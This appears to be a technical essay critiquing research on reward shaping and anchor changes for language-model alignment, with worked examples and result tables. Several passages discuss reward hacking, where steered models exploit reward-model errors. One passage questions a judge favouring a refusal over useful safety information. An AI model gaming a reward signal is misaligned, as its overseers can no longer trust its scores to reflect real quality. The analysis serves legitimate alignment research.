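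Neither transformation counters a base model's bias. The slope of the log-sigmoid never exceeds 1 and the slope of the sigmoid never exceeds ¼, so both shrink the user's preferences. With A as the reference and β = 1, the user who likes B would get the neutral answer 14% of the time under the log-sigmoid and 12% under the sigmoid, down from 23%. A developer can compensate by weakening the penalty, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues had to do to reach the same KL. At a fixed β, overcoming the bias requires a reward that magnifies the user's preferences.

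### A reward provider who moves first

Wang, Lin and colleagues, who devised the political example, ask how a reward should exaggerate. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower then makes the best reply. The leader is a reward provider who knows the user's utility u. The follower is the language model, whose reply to any reward r is the tilt q_r. The provider may pass on a reward that differs from u, and chooses r to maximise

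U(q_r) = Σ q_r(y)u(y), subject to 0 ≤ r(y) ≤ B for every y

Without the bound B, the provider would put an unlimited reward on the user's favourite response, and the model would produce nothing else. Wang, Lin and colleagues justify the bound by citing evidence from Fu and colleagues that bounded rewards reduce reward hacking.

They compare the setup to contract design in economics, where a principal offers payments to an agent whose interests differ from the principal's. The cap on rewards corresponds to a cap on payments. An employer has a reason to pay less than the cap because wages cost money. The provider loses nothing by giving larger rewards, so it sets them at the cap whenever that helps the user.

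### The best bounded reward is a threshold

The paper's main theorem states that the optimal reward is B for responses with utility above a threshold m* and 0 for those below it. At exactly m*, any permitted value is optimal. The threshold varies by prompt and equals the expected utility that the resulting policy achieves on that prompt.

The reason is visible in how expected utility changes when the provider raises the reward of a single response:

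∂U/∂r(y) = q(y)[u(y) − U(q)] / β

If y is better than the policy's current average, raising its reward helps until the reward reaches B, and if y is worse than the average, lowering its reward helps until the reward reaches 0.

Wang, Lin and colleagues turn this into a proof using Lagrange multipliers, for a finite set of responses, and derive the equation for the threshold separately. A shorter argument gives both results. Write w(y) = exp(r(y)/β). The bound on rewards means that each w(y) can be anything from 1 to k, where k = exp(B/β). The policy's expected utility is Σ p(y)w(y)u(y) divided by Σ p(y)w(y), so it is at least m exactly when

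Σ p(y)w(y)[u(y) − m] ≥ 0

For a given m, this sum reaches its largest value, F(m), when w(y) = k for every response with utility above m and w(y) = 1 for every response with utility below m. Some permitted reward achieves a utility of at least m if and only if F(m) ≥ 0. As m rises, every term in F falls continuously, so F crosses zero exactly once. The crossing point m* is the highest utility that any permitted reward can achieve, and the weights that achieve it are those of the threshold reward.

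In the political example, take B = 3 and β = 1, so that k is about 20.1. For thresholds between 1 and 2,

F(m) = 0.9(1 − m) + 0.1 · 20.1 · (2 − m)

which is zero at m = 1.69. That matches the expected utility when the neutral answer gets a reward of 3 and the left-leaning answer gets 0.

With more than two responses, rewarding only the user's favourite may not be optimal. Wang, Lin and colleagues give a five-response example in which the favourite is very unlikely under the base model. Rewarding only the favourite yields an expected utility of 1.06, while a smoothed threshold with the same bound, which also rewards other good responses, yields 1.39.

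### Finding the threshold from samples

A language model has far too many possible responses to compute F exactly. The method therefore draws M responses from the base model, scores each with the user's reward model, and uses the average

F̂(m) = (1/M) Σ (uᵢ − m) · (k if uᵢ ≥ m, otherwise 1)

It then finds the zero by bisection, repeatedly testing the midpoint of an interval and keeping the half that contains the zero. This takes negligible compute compared with generating and scoring the responses. An earlier Stackelberg method for reward design needed second derivatives of the policy, which are impractical to compute for a language model.

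The estimate depends on which responses are sampled. Wang, Lin and colleagues mostly use ten samples (M = 10). In the political example, ten samples would include no neutral answer 35% of the time. All the sampled utilities would then be 1, so the estimated threshold would also be 1, the same as the left-leaning answer's utility. If responses on the threshold get half the maximum reward, as they do in the smoothed version described below, the difference in reward between the two answers is 1.5 instead of 3. The neutral answer then appears 33% of the time instead of 69%. So the method is least reliable for the users it is meant to help, those whose preferred answers are rare.

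A large bound causes a different problem. At B/β = 10, k is about 22,000. If the best of ten samples is one unit better than the average of the rest, the estimated threshold is less than 0.001 below that best sample, so only responses about as good as it get the reward. The team caps k in its experiments to keep the calculation numerically stable.

### The smoothed version and its KL bound

A hard threshold gives the same reward to every response above it, and a tiny change in utility can move a response from 0 to B. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore replace the step with a sigmoid:

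r(y) = B · σ(α[u(y) − m*])

They call α the shaping strength. As α approaches zero, the reward for every response approaches B/2 and the policy approaches the base policy. As α grows, the reward approaches the hard threshold. Expected utility changes continuously with α, and they conclude that if u lies between 0 and B, some α does at least as well as using u directly. A minor exception is when the only utilities are 0 and B, because u is then already the threshold reward and every finite α does slightly worse. They show only that a suitable α exists, so the α a developer picks may not improve on u.

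Close to the threshold, the sigmoid is nearly a straight line with slope αB/4. At B = 12 and α = 1.5, one of the paper's settings, the slope is 4.5. For responses near the threshold, shaping therefore has about the same effect as multiplying the reward strength by 4.5.

The team also proves a limit on drift. The generation-time methods they work with tilt the choice of each token, using scores between 0 and B. Each token can then add at most B/β nats of drift, so a response of T tokens drifts by at most TB/β. With B = 10, β = 1 and 128 tokens, the limit is 1,280 nats, while picking the best of 60,000 samples produces only about 10. The limit therefore rules out almost nothing at such settings, though a smaller B would tighten it.

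When the tilt applies to whole responses, as in the theory, the drift has a much tighter limit of c − 1 − log c, where c = (B/β) · k/(k − 1). At B/β = 3, the limit is 1.01 nats for any base policy and utilities. The shaped reward in the political example drifts 1.00 nats, close to this limit.

### Shaping compared with a weaker penalty

The political example can't show whether shaping is better than changing β, because with only two responses the shaped reward gives the same policy as the true utility at β = 1/3.

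Adding a third response makes the comparison informative. Suppose the base policy gives a bad answer with probability 0.6, a fair one with probability 0.3 and a good one with probability 0.1, and the user values them at 0, 1 and 2. Let B = 2 and β = 1, so that the true utility already satisfies the bound and k is about 7.39. If only the good answer gets the reward, expected utility is (0.3 + 0.2k)/(0.9 + 0.1k) = 1.085. The fair answer is worth less than this, so it is correctly below the threshold.

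In the table below, the ratio spread is the largest value of π(y)/p(y) divided by the smallest.

| Reward used | 1/β | Bad / fair / good | Expected utility | Drift (nats) | Ratio spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | – | 60% / 30% / 10% | 0.500 | 0 | 1 |
| True utility | 1 | 28% / 38% / 34% | 1.064 | 0.30 | 7.4 |
| Threshold | 1 | 37% / 18% / 45% | 1.085 | 0.41 | 7.4 |
| True utility | 1.17 | 23% / 37% / 40% | 1.167 | 0.41 | 10.3 |

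At the same β and with the same bound, optimizing the threshold reward beats optimizing the true utility, as the theorem implies, but it also drifts further from the base model. When the true utility is allowed the same drift, its gain over 1.064 is about five times the threshold reward's. The threshold reward wastes drift because it scores the fair answer the same as the bad one. The bad answer keeps 37% of the probability, though moving some of it to the fair answer would have helped the user and added little KL.

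The threshold reward is also sensitive to B, as its designers feared. If B drops from 2 to 1.5, the threshold falls below 1 and the fair answer's reward jumps from 0 to 1.5. The smoothed version avoids this jump, but at α = 3, the value in the five-response example, its expected utility is 1.004 with a KL drift of 0.24 nats. That is worse than using the true utility as the reward at β = 1, and almost exactly what an ordinary tilt achieves with the same drift. The smoothed version does better than the true utility only when α exceeds about 5.6.

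Wang, Lin and colleagues also argue that shaping differs from tuning β because the threshold depends on the prompt, so each prompt in effect gets its own reward strength. This is true, but it isn't an advantage if the utilities are accurate, because a single β for all prompts already gives the highest average utility for a given average drift.

The threshold reward does not account for how much each prompt matters to the user. Suppose the base policy is equally likely to give either of two answers, and the better answer is worth 2 units more to the user on half the prompts and 0.2 units more on the rest. With B = 1 and β = 1, the policy under the threshold reward gives the better answer 73% of the time on every prompt, an average gain of 0.25 units over the base policy. Using the true utility as the reward, at a strength of 0.75, produces the same average drift. The policy then gives the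 better answer 82% of the time on the 2-unit prompts and 54% of the time on the 0.2-unit prompts, an average gain of 0.32 units. Prompt-specific shaping could still help if the scale of a learned reward varies between prompts for reasons unrelated to how much they matter to the user.

### When a limit on probability ratios is the right one

The threshold theorem and the equal-drift result are both correct, because they concern different constraints. If a reward lies between 0 and B, the ratio spread of its tilt is at most exp(B/β). Conversely, any policy π within that spread is the tilt of a permitted reward, namely β log[π(y)/p(y)] minus its minimum over y. Choosing a reward is therefore equivalent to choosing a policy within the spread limit, and the threshold reward gives the policy with the highest expected utility. Under a KL budget, the optimal reward is the true utility, with β set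 to use the whole budget.

The reward's spread is the right thing to constrain when a provider can't change β. For example, a company might run the tuning or generation system with a fixed penalty and accept personal reward models from outside providers on a fixed scale. A provider can then choose any reward between 0 and B, and the threshold reward is best for the user. A developer who controls β and cares about KL would do better to weaken the penalty and use the true utility.

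The computation needed to sample from a policy can also depend on probability ratios. Rejection sampling draws responses from the base model and accepts each with a probability proportional to π(y)/p(y). The average number of draws per accepted response equals the largest value of this ratio. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) points out that for the KL tilt this number can grow exponentially with the range of rewards divided by β. The threshold reward has no general advantage here. In the three-response case, its policy needs an average of 4.5 draws per accepted response, compared with 4.0 for the true utility's policy at the same drift.

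The most important reason to limit ratios is error in the reward model. Suppose a developer knows only that the average absolute error on the base model's responses is δ. All of that error might be on the one response whose probability rises by the largest factor, so the estimate of a policy's utility could be wrong by δ times the largest ratio. Capping the ratio limits the error in this estimate, however unevenly the reward model's errors are distributed.

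KL gives no such protection against heavy-tailed errors. The construction by Kwa and colleagues raises the probability of an error larger than t to c/t, which adds roughly c to the average reward. As t grows, the required KL shrinks to zero, because large errors are not very rare in a heavy-tailed distribution. Under a ratio limit, their probability could rise only by a fixed factor. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward function prevents the failure. The bound has to apply to each response, because squashing only the average reward still lets a few extreme errors raise it.

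A developer who knows the mean squared error can use a less strict limit. Huang, Block and colleagues show that the possible loss then depends on the average ratio over the policy's own responses, C = Σ π(y)²/p(y), rather than the largest ratio. If ε is the root mean squared error on the base model's responses, no method can guarantee a loss below about ¼ · ε√C in every case. This favours the chi-squared penalty that Huang, Zhan and colleagues proposed for training. Its optimal policy multiplies each base probability by max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β), where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Probability ratios therefore grow linearly with reward, whereas they grow exponentially under KL and rise in a single step under the ratio limit. The largest ratio is usually far above the average, so limiting it gives up more utility than this kind of error requires. When answers are either right or wrong,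 the best policy raises the probability of every right answer by the same factor, so the largest and average ratios are equal. The threshold reward also has no advantage in that case over the true utility, which already has only two levels.

Reward errors are a reason for a ceiling on how far a response's probability can rise, but the spread also sets a floor on how far it can fall. In the three-response case, the threshold reward multiplies the good answer's probability by 4.5. With the same ceiling and no floor, a policy could give the good answer 45% of the time, the fair one 55% and the bad one never. Expected utility would be 1.45 instead of 1.085, at a drift of 1.01 nats. A developer might want the floor to preserve diversity, or because the reward model's low scores are as doubtful as its high ones. But if a user objects to a habit of the base model, the floor keeps some probability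 on the responses they want to get rid of.

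## Experiments with shaped rewards during generation

The threshold theorem assumes exact sampling from the exponential tilt, which takes too much computation to be practical in real systems. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their shaped reward in two methods that steer a fixed model's output one token at a time. With these methods, a provider could in principle use a different reward for each user.

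### Steering one token at a time

Let s be the prompt plus the text so far, and z a candidate for the next token. Under the tilt, the probability of z is

q(z|s) ∝ p(z|s) · E[exp(r/β) | s, z]

where E averages over the ways the base model might finish the response after z. Estimating that average directly would mean writing many complete responses before choosing each token.

Controlled decoding avoids this with a second network. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train this network to predict E[r | s, z], the average final reward if the base model continues from z. They then sample tokens with probability proportional to p(z|s) · exp(E[r | s, z]/β). This differs slightly from the tilt. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 1, while another leads to 0 or 2 with equal chance. Controlled decoding leaves their relative odds unchanged, whereas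 at β = 1 the tilt multiplies the odds of the second relative to the first by 1.54. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-level objective is more restrictive than the usual one.

The other method, ARGS (alignment as reward-guided search; Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024), appends each of the model's k most likely next tokens to the text and scores the unfinished results with an ordinary reward model. It makes no predictions and needs no extra network, but it applies a reward model trained on complete responses to fragments. As Khanov and colleagues increased the weight on the reward, the average reward rose and then fell. They suspect that a high weight favours short-term gains over the response as a whole.

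Both methods can sample tokens, but Wang and colleagues always pick the candidate with the highest value of log p(z|s) + reward/β, so a preference either changes the choice or has no effect on it. At 1/β = 0.5, the strength they use for ARGS, a token with a base probability of 0.1 is chosen over one with 0.9 only if its reward is at least 4.4 higher.

### Where the shaping enters

For controlled decoding, Wang and colleagues shaped the rewards before training. They sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 prompts, scored them, estimated a threshold for each prompt, and passed the scores through the sigmoid. They then trained the network to predict the shaped reward instead of the original.

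ARGS has no complete responses to compare, so the shaped version computes a new threshold at every token from the rewards of the ten most likely candidates, weighted by base probability. The threshold now separates better next tokens from worse ones, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

Two practical adjustments take the experiments further from the theory. First, Wang and colleagues cap k = exp(B/β) at 2. If rewards followed a normal distribution, this cap would place the threshold about 0.28 standard deviations above the base model's average. The theorem's optimal threshold, with B = 10 and 1/β = 0.5, would be 1.85 standard deviations above it.

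The second adjustment limits B to the gap between the highest and lowest rewards among the candidates, or to 1.5 times that gap for controlled decoding. Wang and colleagues set this limit to avoid exaggerating trivial differences. In ARGS, however, it prevents the shaped rewards from spanning a wider range than the original ones, and with only two candidates shaping always narrows the gap. If we apply these rules to the political example at β = 1, with α = 2 as in their Qwen tests, the neutral answer appears 15% of the time, compared with 23% under the true utility. Shaping in ARGS therefore can't produce the simple exaggeration that would be useful in the example. With more candidates, it can still stretch differences near the threshold while compressing those at the extremes.

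### Rewards in six settings

The prompts came from HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and from SHP, a collection of Reddit posts with readers' preferences between replies. Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct generated the responses. Both models had already been tuned for chat, so the "base policy" here reflects that tuning. Two public Skywork reward models served as proxies for the user's utility.

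Wang and colleagues compared the shaped reward with the plain reward and two rescalings. Min-max scaling maps the lowest candidate reward to 0 and the highest to B. Mean-std scaling subtracts the candidates' mean and divides by their standard deviation. The table shows average reward over 1,000 test prompts. The last column is the share of 300 comparisons in which GPT-4 scored the shaped method's response at least as high as the plain method's.

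| Setting | Base | Plain | Min-max | Mean-std | Shaped | Win or tie against plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.02 | 3.33 | 66.7% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen, controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 69.0% |
| SHP, Qwen, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.40 | 75.3% |
| SHP, Qwen, controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 2.65 | 3.37 | 64.0% |
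| HH-RLHF, Llama, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 0.37 | 2.04 | 59.3% |
| SHP, Llama, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 2.83 | 3.29 | 66.7% |

The shaped reward scored highest in every row, beating the plain reward by 0.10 to 0.32. Diversity and coherence differed by at most 0.01 between the two. These gains in reward are small on the Bradley–Terry scale. If every response improved by 0.10, the reward model would predict that people prefer the new response 52.5% of the time. With an improvement of 0.32, it would predict 58%.

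The same pattern held with a larger model. Using ARGS with Gemma-2-27B on 600 prompts, the average reward was −7.74 for the base policy, −6.80 for the plain reward, −6.48 for min-max scaling and −6.31 for the shaped reward. (Each reward model has its own zero point, so a negative score doesn't mean that the responses were bad.)

Wang and colleagues give no error bars, but some of their other results suggest how much the averages move by chance. When they added random noise to the reward that guided ARGS on SHP, the plain method's true average rose from 3.26 to 3.31. Noise shouldn't help, so differences of about 0.05 probably mean little. Shaping's lead of 0.10 on HH-RLHF is only twice that. Shaping came out ahead in all seven tests, which is better evidence than any one of the gaps.

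### What GPT-4 preferred

Averaged over the six settings, the shaped method won or tied 66.8% of comparisons against the plain reward, 69.6% against min-max scaling and 66.7% against mean-std scaling. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that reward hacking did not cause the gains.

Counting ties as successes inflates these figures. If a share t of comparisons between equally good methods end in ties, each method wins or ties (1 + t)/2 of the time. A tie rate of one third would therefore produce 67% with no difference in quality, and a tie rate of 19% would produce the 59.3% seen in the weakest setting. Ties are probably common on a ten-point scale, but Wang and colleagues don't report them separately.

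GPT-4's judgments also bear little relation to the gaps in average reward. With ARGS, leads of 0.10 on HH-RLHF with Qwen and 0.32 on SHP with Llama both correspond to a win-or-tie rate of 66.7%. On HH-RLHF with Llama, the shaped method led the plain reward by 0.17 and mean-std scaling by 1.67, but it won or tied 59.3% of the time against each. If average reward predicted GPT-4's judgments well, the 1.67 lead should have produced a higher rate than the 0.17 lead.

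The sample responses suggest what the judge may have been reacting to. In one SHP example, a nervous student asks for advice about a first conference talk. The plain method's answer begins with the model's reasoning about what "this user" needs and breaks off before giving any advice. The shaped answer addresses the student directly and is clearly better, but switching off the visible reasoning might have achieved the same thing.

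In another example, someone asks how to dispose of electronic waste improperly. The plain answer warns against it and lists improper methods as things to avoid, while the shaped answer declines and offers help with proper disposal. GPT-4 is instructed to rate harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which probably favours the refusal, though some users would find the list more useful.

The main comparison also leaves out the base policy, so the GPT-4 results don't show how the shaped method compares with no steering. A user deciding whether to turn steering on would want to know this.

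### Stronger steering and caps

Wang and colleagues did compare plain ARGS with the base policy, in a separate test on HH-RLHF with Qwen. They raised the reward strength from 0.5 to 2.0 in steps of 0.5 and had GPT-4 judge 300 responses at each step. There was no sign of reward hacking at 0.5, but at higher strengths the win-or-tie rate fell below 40%, as mentioned earlier. Counting ties with wins makes the finding stronger here, because ARGS must have lost outright more than 60% of the time.

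They then repeated the test with a cap on each candidate token's reward. Caps of 5 and 2 lowered the average reward, but GPT-4 rated the responses higher than those from uncapped ARGS at the larger strengths. With the cap at 2, reward hacking didn't appear at any strength they tried.

This is good evidence for limiting rewards, though it says nothing about thresholds, because a cap simply replaces any reward above the limit with the limit. Wang and colleagues compared capping with shaping on SHP, using Qwen:

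| Reward | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Capped | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Sigmoid centred on the candidates' mean | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Shaped | 3.40 | 3.37 |

They attribute the weak results for capping to its failure to distinguish good responses from excellent ones. The third row differs from the fourth only in where the sigmoid is centred. With k capped at 2, the two centres should be close together, so a gain of 0.19 for controlled decoding is surprisingly large. The ARGS result may have another explanation. The mean, as they define it, counts all ten candidate tokens equally, while the shaped version weights them by probability, so the two averages can be very different when the base model strongly favours one token.

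### Settings, noise and cost

The sharpness of the sigmoid considerably affects the results. For controlled decoding on SHP, the chosen setting of B = 10 and α = 2 gave 3.37. Changing α to 1 lowered this to 3.16, and changing it to 3 gave 3.23, so either change lost at least half of the advantage over the plain reward. When Wang and colleagues applied the settings they had chosen for controlled decoding on HH-RLHF to ARGS, they got 3.24, the same as with min-max scaling. They interpret these tests as a sign of robustness because the shaped reward never fell below the best alternative.

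With a tight bound B, making the sigmoid steeper by increasing α kept helping, and even the hard threshold worked well. With a loose bound, reward rose at first and then fell as α increased. A steep sigmoid with a large B gives a few tokens a very large bonus and the rest nothing, which can pull the text far from what the base model would write.

The noise test added an independent normal error with standard deviation 1 to every reward used for steering. The shaped method's true reward hardly changed, falling from 3.33 to 3.31 on HH-RLHF and staying at 3.40 on SHP. This kind of error is fairly harmless because it favours different tokens at each step and tends to cancel out. It doesn't resemble the errors that cause reward hacking, which consistently favour the same kind of text.

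A more demanding test used one reward model for steering and another for scoring:

| Steering reward | Scoring reward | Method | Plain | Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | ARGS | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| UltraRM | Skywork-Llama | Controlled decoding | −0.97 | −0.66 |
| Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM | ARGS | −4.58 | −4.52 |

UltraRM is a public reward model from a different developer. The last gain is only 0.06, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the two reward models rank responses differently. They had each model rank the same ten responses to each prompt. UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen disagreed on 40% of pairs and chose the same best response for only 20% of prompts, compared with 10% expected by chance. UltraRM and Skywork-Llama disagreed on 31% of pairs. The scoring models use different scales, so the sizes of the gains aren't strictly comparable.

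This may be the paper's most informative result for an individual user. These reward models all learned from pooled judgments about what makes a good response, yet their rewards still differ this much. A particular person's preferences could easily be as far from Skywork-Qwen's rewards as UltraRM's rewards are, and shaping a public reward might then bring that person almost no benefit.

Finding the threshold adds only about 0.03 seconds to a 128-token response in ARGS, and nothing to controlled decoding, where the shaping is already complete. ARGS itself is slow because the reward model has to score ten candidates for every token. Wang and colleagues report 14 seconds per response in one place and about 30 in another. Doubling the candidates to 20 nearly doubled the time and raised the shaped reward from 3.33 to 3.40, but lowered the plain reward from 3.23 to 3.20.

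### Controlled decoding on Llama

Controlled decoding on Llama is missing from the main results because it didn't work even with the plain reward. With the Skywork reward on HH-RLHF, responses got worse as soon as Wang and colleagues turned the steering on. With UltraRM, the best improvement was 0.06, which they describe as indistinguishable from noise. Doubling the training data or trying other learning rates and network designs didn't help.

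They reasonably conclude that the decoding method is at fault, and suggest that its network failed to generalise to new prompts. But the averages cover only settings where steering already worked, so a provider who adopts shaped controlled decoding for a new model can't assume there will be a working method for shaping to improve.

Mudgal and colleagues, in the original work on controlled decoding, had already found that choosing one token at a time improved helpfulness and harmlessness only a little. In 63% of cases, their networks picked the response that people preferred, compared with 71% for the reward model the networks learned from. A second version draws several continuations, each a block of tokens long, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and repeats. It did much better, but still didn't match best-of-n on this task. Wang and colleagues tested shaping only with the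 token-by-token version.

ARGS is also a modest baseline. In the original study, GPT-4 rated its responses at least as good as greedy decoding's 64% of the time, but only 54% and 55% of the time against two ordinary sampling methods. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, tested it independently with Llama-3.1-8B and a newer Skywork reward. On HH-RLHF prompts, a Gemini judge gave average scores of 8.03 to the unsteered model, 8.12 to ARGS, 8.57 to rejection sampling and 8.67 to best-of-64. ARGS did much better on multiple-choice science questions, where it raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, almost level with best-of-64. For open-ended helpfulness, generating more responses and choosing among them seems to be a stronger competitor than any method in the main comparison.

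### Shape or strength

Shaping can multiply reward differences near the threshold by up to 4.5, so one could object that it only increases the reward strength.

The limit on B weakens this objection. For controlled decoding at B = 12 and α = 1.5, the multiplier reaches 4.5 only when the ten sampled rewards span at least 8 units. If they span 4, it is 2.25, and if they span less than about 1.8, shaping shrinks every difference. Wang and colleagues also tuned the plain methods before the comparison, raising their strength, 1/β, until performance stopped improving or reward hacking set in. They settled on 0.5 for ARGS and 1.5 for controlled decoding, and used these values for every reward. The sweep with plain ARGS confirms that a higher strength would have made its responses worse, at least on HH-RLHF with Qwen.

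The tuning was still uneven, since the shaped reward had 15 combinations of B and α to try in addition to the one number that the plain methods could adjust. For ARGS, 0.5 was also the lowest strength in the published sweep. If the tuning used the same grid, a value of 0.3 or 0.7 might have narrowed the gap.

Measuring drift would help settle the matter, but Wang and colleagues report only a loose theoretical limit. Their policy always picks the top-scoring token, so it gives a single response y to each prompt, and its KL divergence from the base policy is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability of y under the base policy. If every token in a 128-token response had a base probability of one half, the divergence would be 89 nats. The scoring rule already uses these log probabilities, so adding them up would have taken very little extra computation. Mudgal and colleagues plotted win rates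 against KL for each method, and a similar plot would show whether shaping gives better responses for the same drift or only moves further along the same curve.

The experiments also don't test the claim that motivates the method, because none includes a user whose preferences conflict with the base model's tendencies. Wang and colleagues could have taken a reward model for someone who wants, say, short or politically neutral answers, and measured how often the steered model produced such answers. Their results show that shaping can raise the score from a general-purpose reward model, but not that it can overcome a bias that one person dislikes.

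No independent group seems to have replicated the shaping results so far. Wang and colleagues leave tests during training to future work and mention GRPO as a candidate. GRPO would suit the theory better than token-level steering because it scores complete responses and already samples a group of them for each prompt. The standard version also divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so multiplying every reward by a constant has no effect. Any remaining benefit would have to come from the shape of the reward.

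## Changing the anchor instead of the reward

Reward shaping counters a base model's bias by exaggerating the reward. Another approach keeps the reward and changes the *anchor*, the policy toward which the KL penalty pulls. On paper, the two are interchangeable. Tilting a new anchor a(y) by the reward r gives the same policy as tilting the base policy p(y) by

r(y) + β log[a(y)/p(y)]

The equal-drift result therefore still holds. If r is the user's true utility, no other anchor gives more utility for the same drift from the base model. A new anchor makes sense when the old one has tendencies that aren't worth keeping. If an even split replaces the 90/10 base policy in the first example, the user who likes B gets it 73% of the time at β = 1 instead of 23%, but the model drifts 1.13 nats from the original base policy instead of 0.07.

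The experiments below used pooled preference data, general reward models, automated judges and questions with correct answers. None of them measured how well a model served a particular person.

### How DPO uses the base policy

DPO, which needs no separate reward model, trains the language model directly on recorded comparisons. For a comparison that response w won and response l lost, let m = log[π(w)/π(l)] be the policy's log-odds in favour of the winner, and let m₀ = log[p(w)/p(l)] be the base policy's. At the exponential tilt, r(w) − r(l) = β(m − m₀). Putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

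log(1 + exp(−β(m − m₀)))

Training lowers the loss by raising m, and the strength of each push is proportional to the weight

1 / (1 + exp(β(m − m₀)))

The weight is one half at the start, when the policy equals the base policy, and shrinks as m rises above m₀.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, argue that the weight often shrinks too soon, which they call *premature satisfaction*. Suppose β = 1 and the base policy makes the winner 148 times less likely than the loser, so that m₀ = −5. Once training has raised m to −1, the weight is about 0.02, although the policy still favours the loser by 2.7 to 1. If m₀ were zero, the weight would be 0.73.

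Whether this is a fault depends on what DPO is supposed to do. If 98.2% of people preferred w, the true reward difference would be 4, and the tilt would have a margin of −5 + 4 = −1. At that margin, the many weak pushes toward w would balance the few strong pushes toward l. DPO would have stopped at the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, so the complaint would apply to the penalty rather than to DPO.

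However, the balance requires repeated judgments of the same pair. If each pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as m grows, and the weight affects only the speed of learning. If the base model strongly disagrees with a label, that pair may still be ranked the wrong way when training ends. This is more likely when the comparisons contain responses that the base model would rarely write, which is the same kind of mismatch that matters for the distortion bounds.

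Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, go further and claim that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the RLHF optimum favours the winner of every comparison. This seems wrong. Whichever response the RLHF optimum favours, DPO has the same optimum if each comparison is labelled repeatedly, and no finite optimum if each is labelled only once.

Their condition is still useful because it identifies the pairs for which full KL tuning would leave the losing response more probable than the winning one. This happens when m₀ is below −[r(w) − r(l)]/β, which was true of 45.5% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. Yuan and colleagues similarly found that even a model already tuned on preferences gave the losing response a higher probability in about 45% of pairs.

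These figures probably overstate how often the base model's preferences are wrong. Like the measure used to test preference matching, they come from comparing the probabilities of two particular strings, which depend strongly on length. In Yang and colleagues' data, the base margins had a standard deviation of 47 nats, while the reward shifted the margin by only 0.20 nats on average. With that spread, differences in length and wording alone could make the preferred response less probable than the rejected one in nearly half the pairs.

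### Ignoring the base model when it disagrees

Yuan and colleagues propose a small change, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, which replaces m₀ in the loss with

max{0, m₀}

HyPO treats the base policy as neutral about a pair if the base policy favours the loser, and changes nothing otherwise.

We can work out what this does to the users who choose between A and B. Suppose each supplies unlimited comparisons with κ = 1, and let β = 1. When A wins a comparison, the base margin is log 9 and HyPO keeps it. When B wins, the base margin is −log 9 and HyPO sets it to zero. Balancing the two kinds of push gives the following chances of answer B:

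| User | Base policy | DPO | HyPO | Even anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A by one unit | 10% | 4% | 6% | 27% |
| Indifferent | 10% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Prefers B by one unit | 10% | 23% | 65% | 73% |

HyPO gives the user who likes B most of the benefit of an even anchor and leaves the user who likes A only slightly worse off. The drift for the user who likes B is 0.89 nats, the same amount that ordinary tuning needs to reach 65%. HyPO also moves the policy for the indifferent user, so it weakens the base model's tendencies even when the user has no objection to them.

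In the best-controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on about 61,000 comparisons with DPO and with the bare HyPO rule, keeping everything else the same. They scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's responses with GPT-4's own. The length-corrected win rate was 24.3% with DPO and 28.8% with HyPO. In direct comparisons, HyPO beat DPO 55.9% of the time.

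The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version with two more changes. It uses a model already tuned with another preference method as the anchor, and it requires an extra fixed margin on every pair. For Llama-3-8B, this version scored 34.7%, so the clipping rule accounts for less than half of the improvement over DPO.

The clean experiment also used β = 0.01. At that setting, the weights in the worked case would be nearly equal, 0.49 under DPO and 0.50 under HyPO. Even with a base margin of −50 and a policy margin of −1, they would be 0.38 and 0.50. Severe premature satisfaction must therefore have been rare in this run, and much of the gain may come from giving somewhat more weight to the pairs where the base model disagreed with the label.

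Yuan and colleagues don't report drift, but they tested whether the model kept its abilities. Average scores on six standard benchmarks were higher after HyPO than before preference tuning in all four of their main settings. Scores on school mathematics fell in all four, by 0.6 to 4.5 points, and were lower than DPO's in three. They also warn that HyPO learns a wrong label faster than DPO does when the base model correctly favors the other response. For a user with unusual tastes, a label that conflicts with the base model's ranking might reflect a real preference or a careless click, and the rule can't distinguish the two.

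### Starting from a deliberately bad base model

Yang and colleagues add a bonus to the KL-penalised objective, equal to γ times the policy's average margin in favour of the winners. Their method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), turns this into an extra margin that the policy has to achieve on each pair:

γ[1/p(w) + 1/p(l)]

They use the base probabilities in place of the unknown optimal ones. Taken literally, the formula fails for long text, because a response of a few hundred tokens can easily have a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰, which would make the required margin enormous and the weight 1 on every pair. The experiments presumably use some rescaled probability, such as an average per token.

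One of their tests is the closest experiment in this section to the situation of the user who likes B. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a bad habit by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of a preference dataset. They then trained the resulting model, as the base policy, on the remaining comparisons. The length-corrected win rate was 15% to 17% with DPO and 24% to 28% with CPO. A changed target can help a model unlearn a habit that ordinary DPO largely preserves, at least when nearly everyone dislikes the habit and the data contains many examples of something better.

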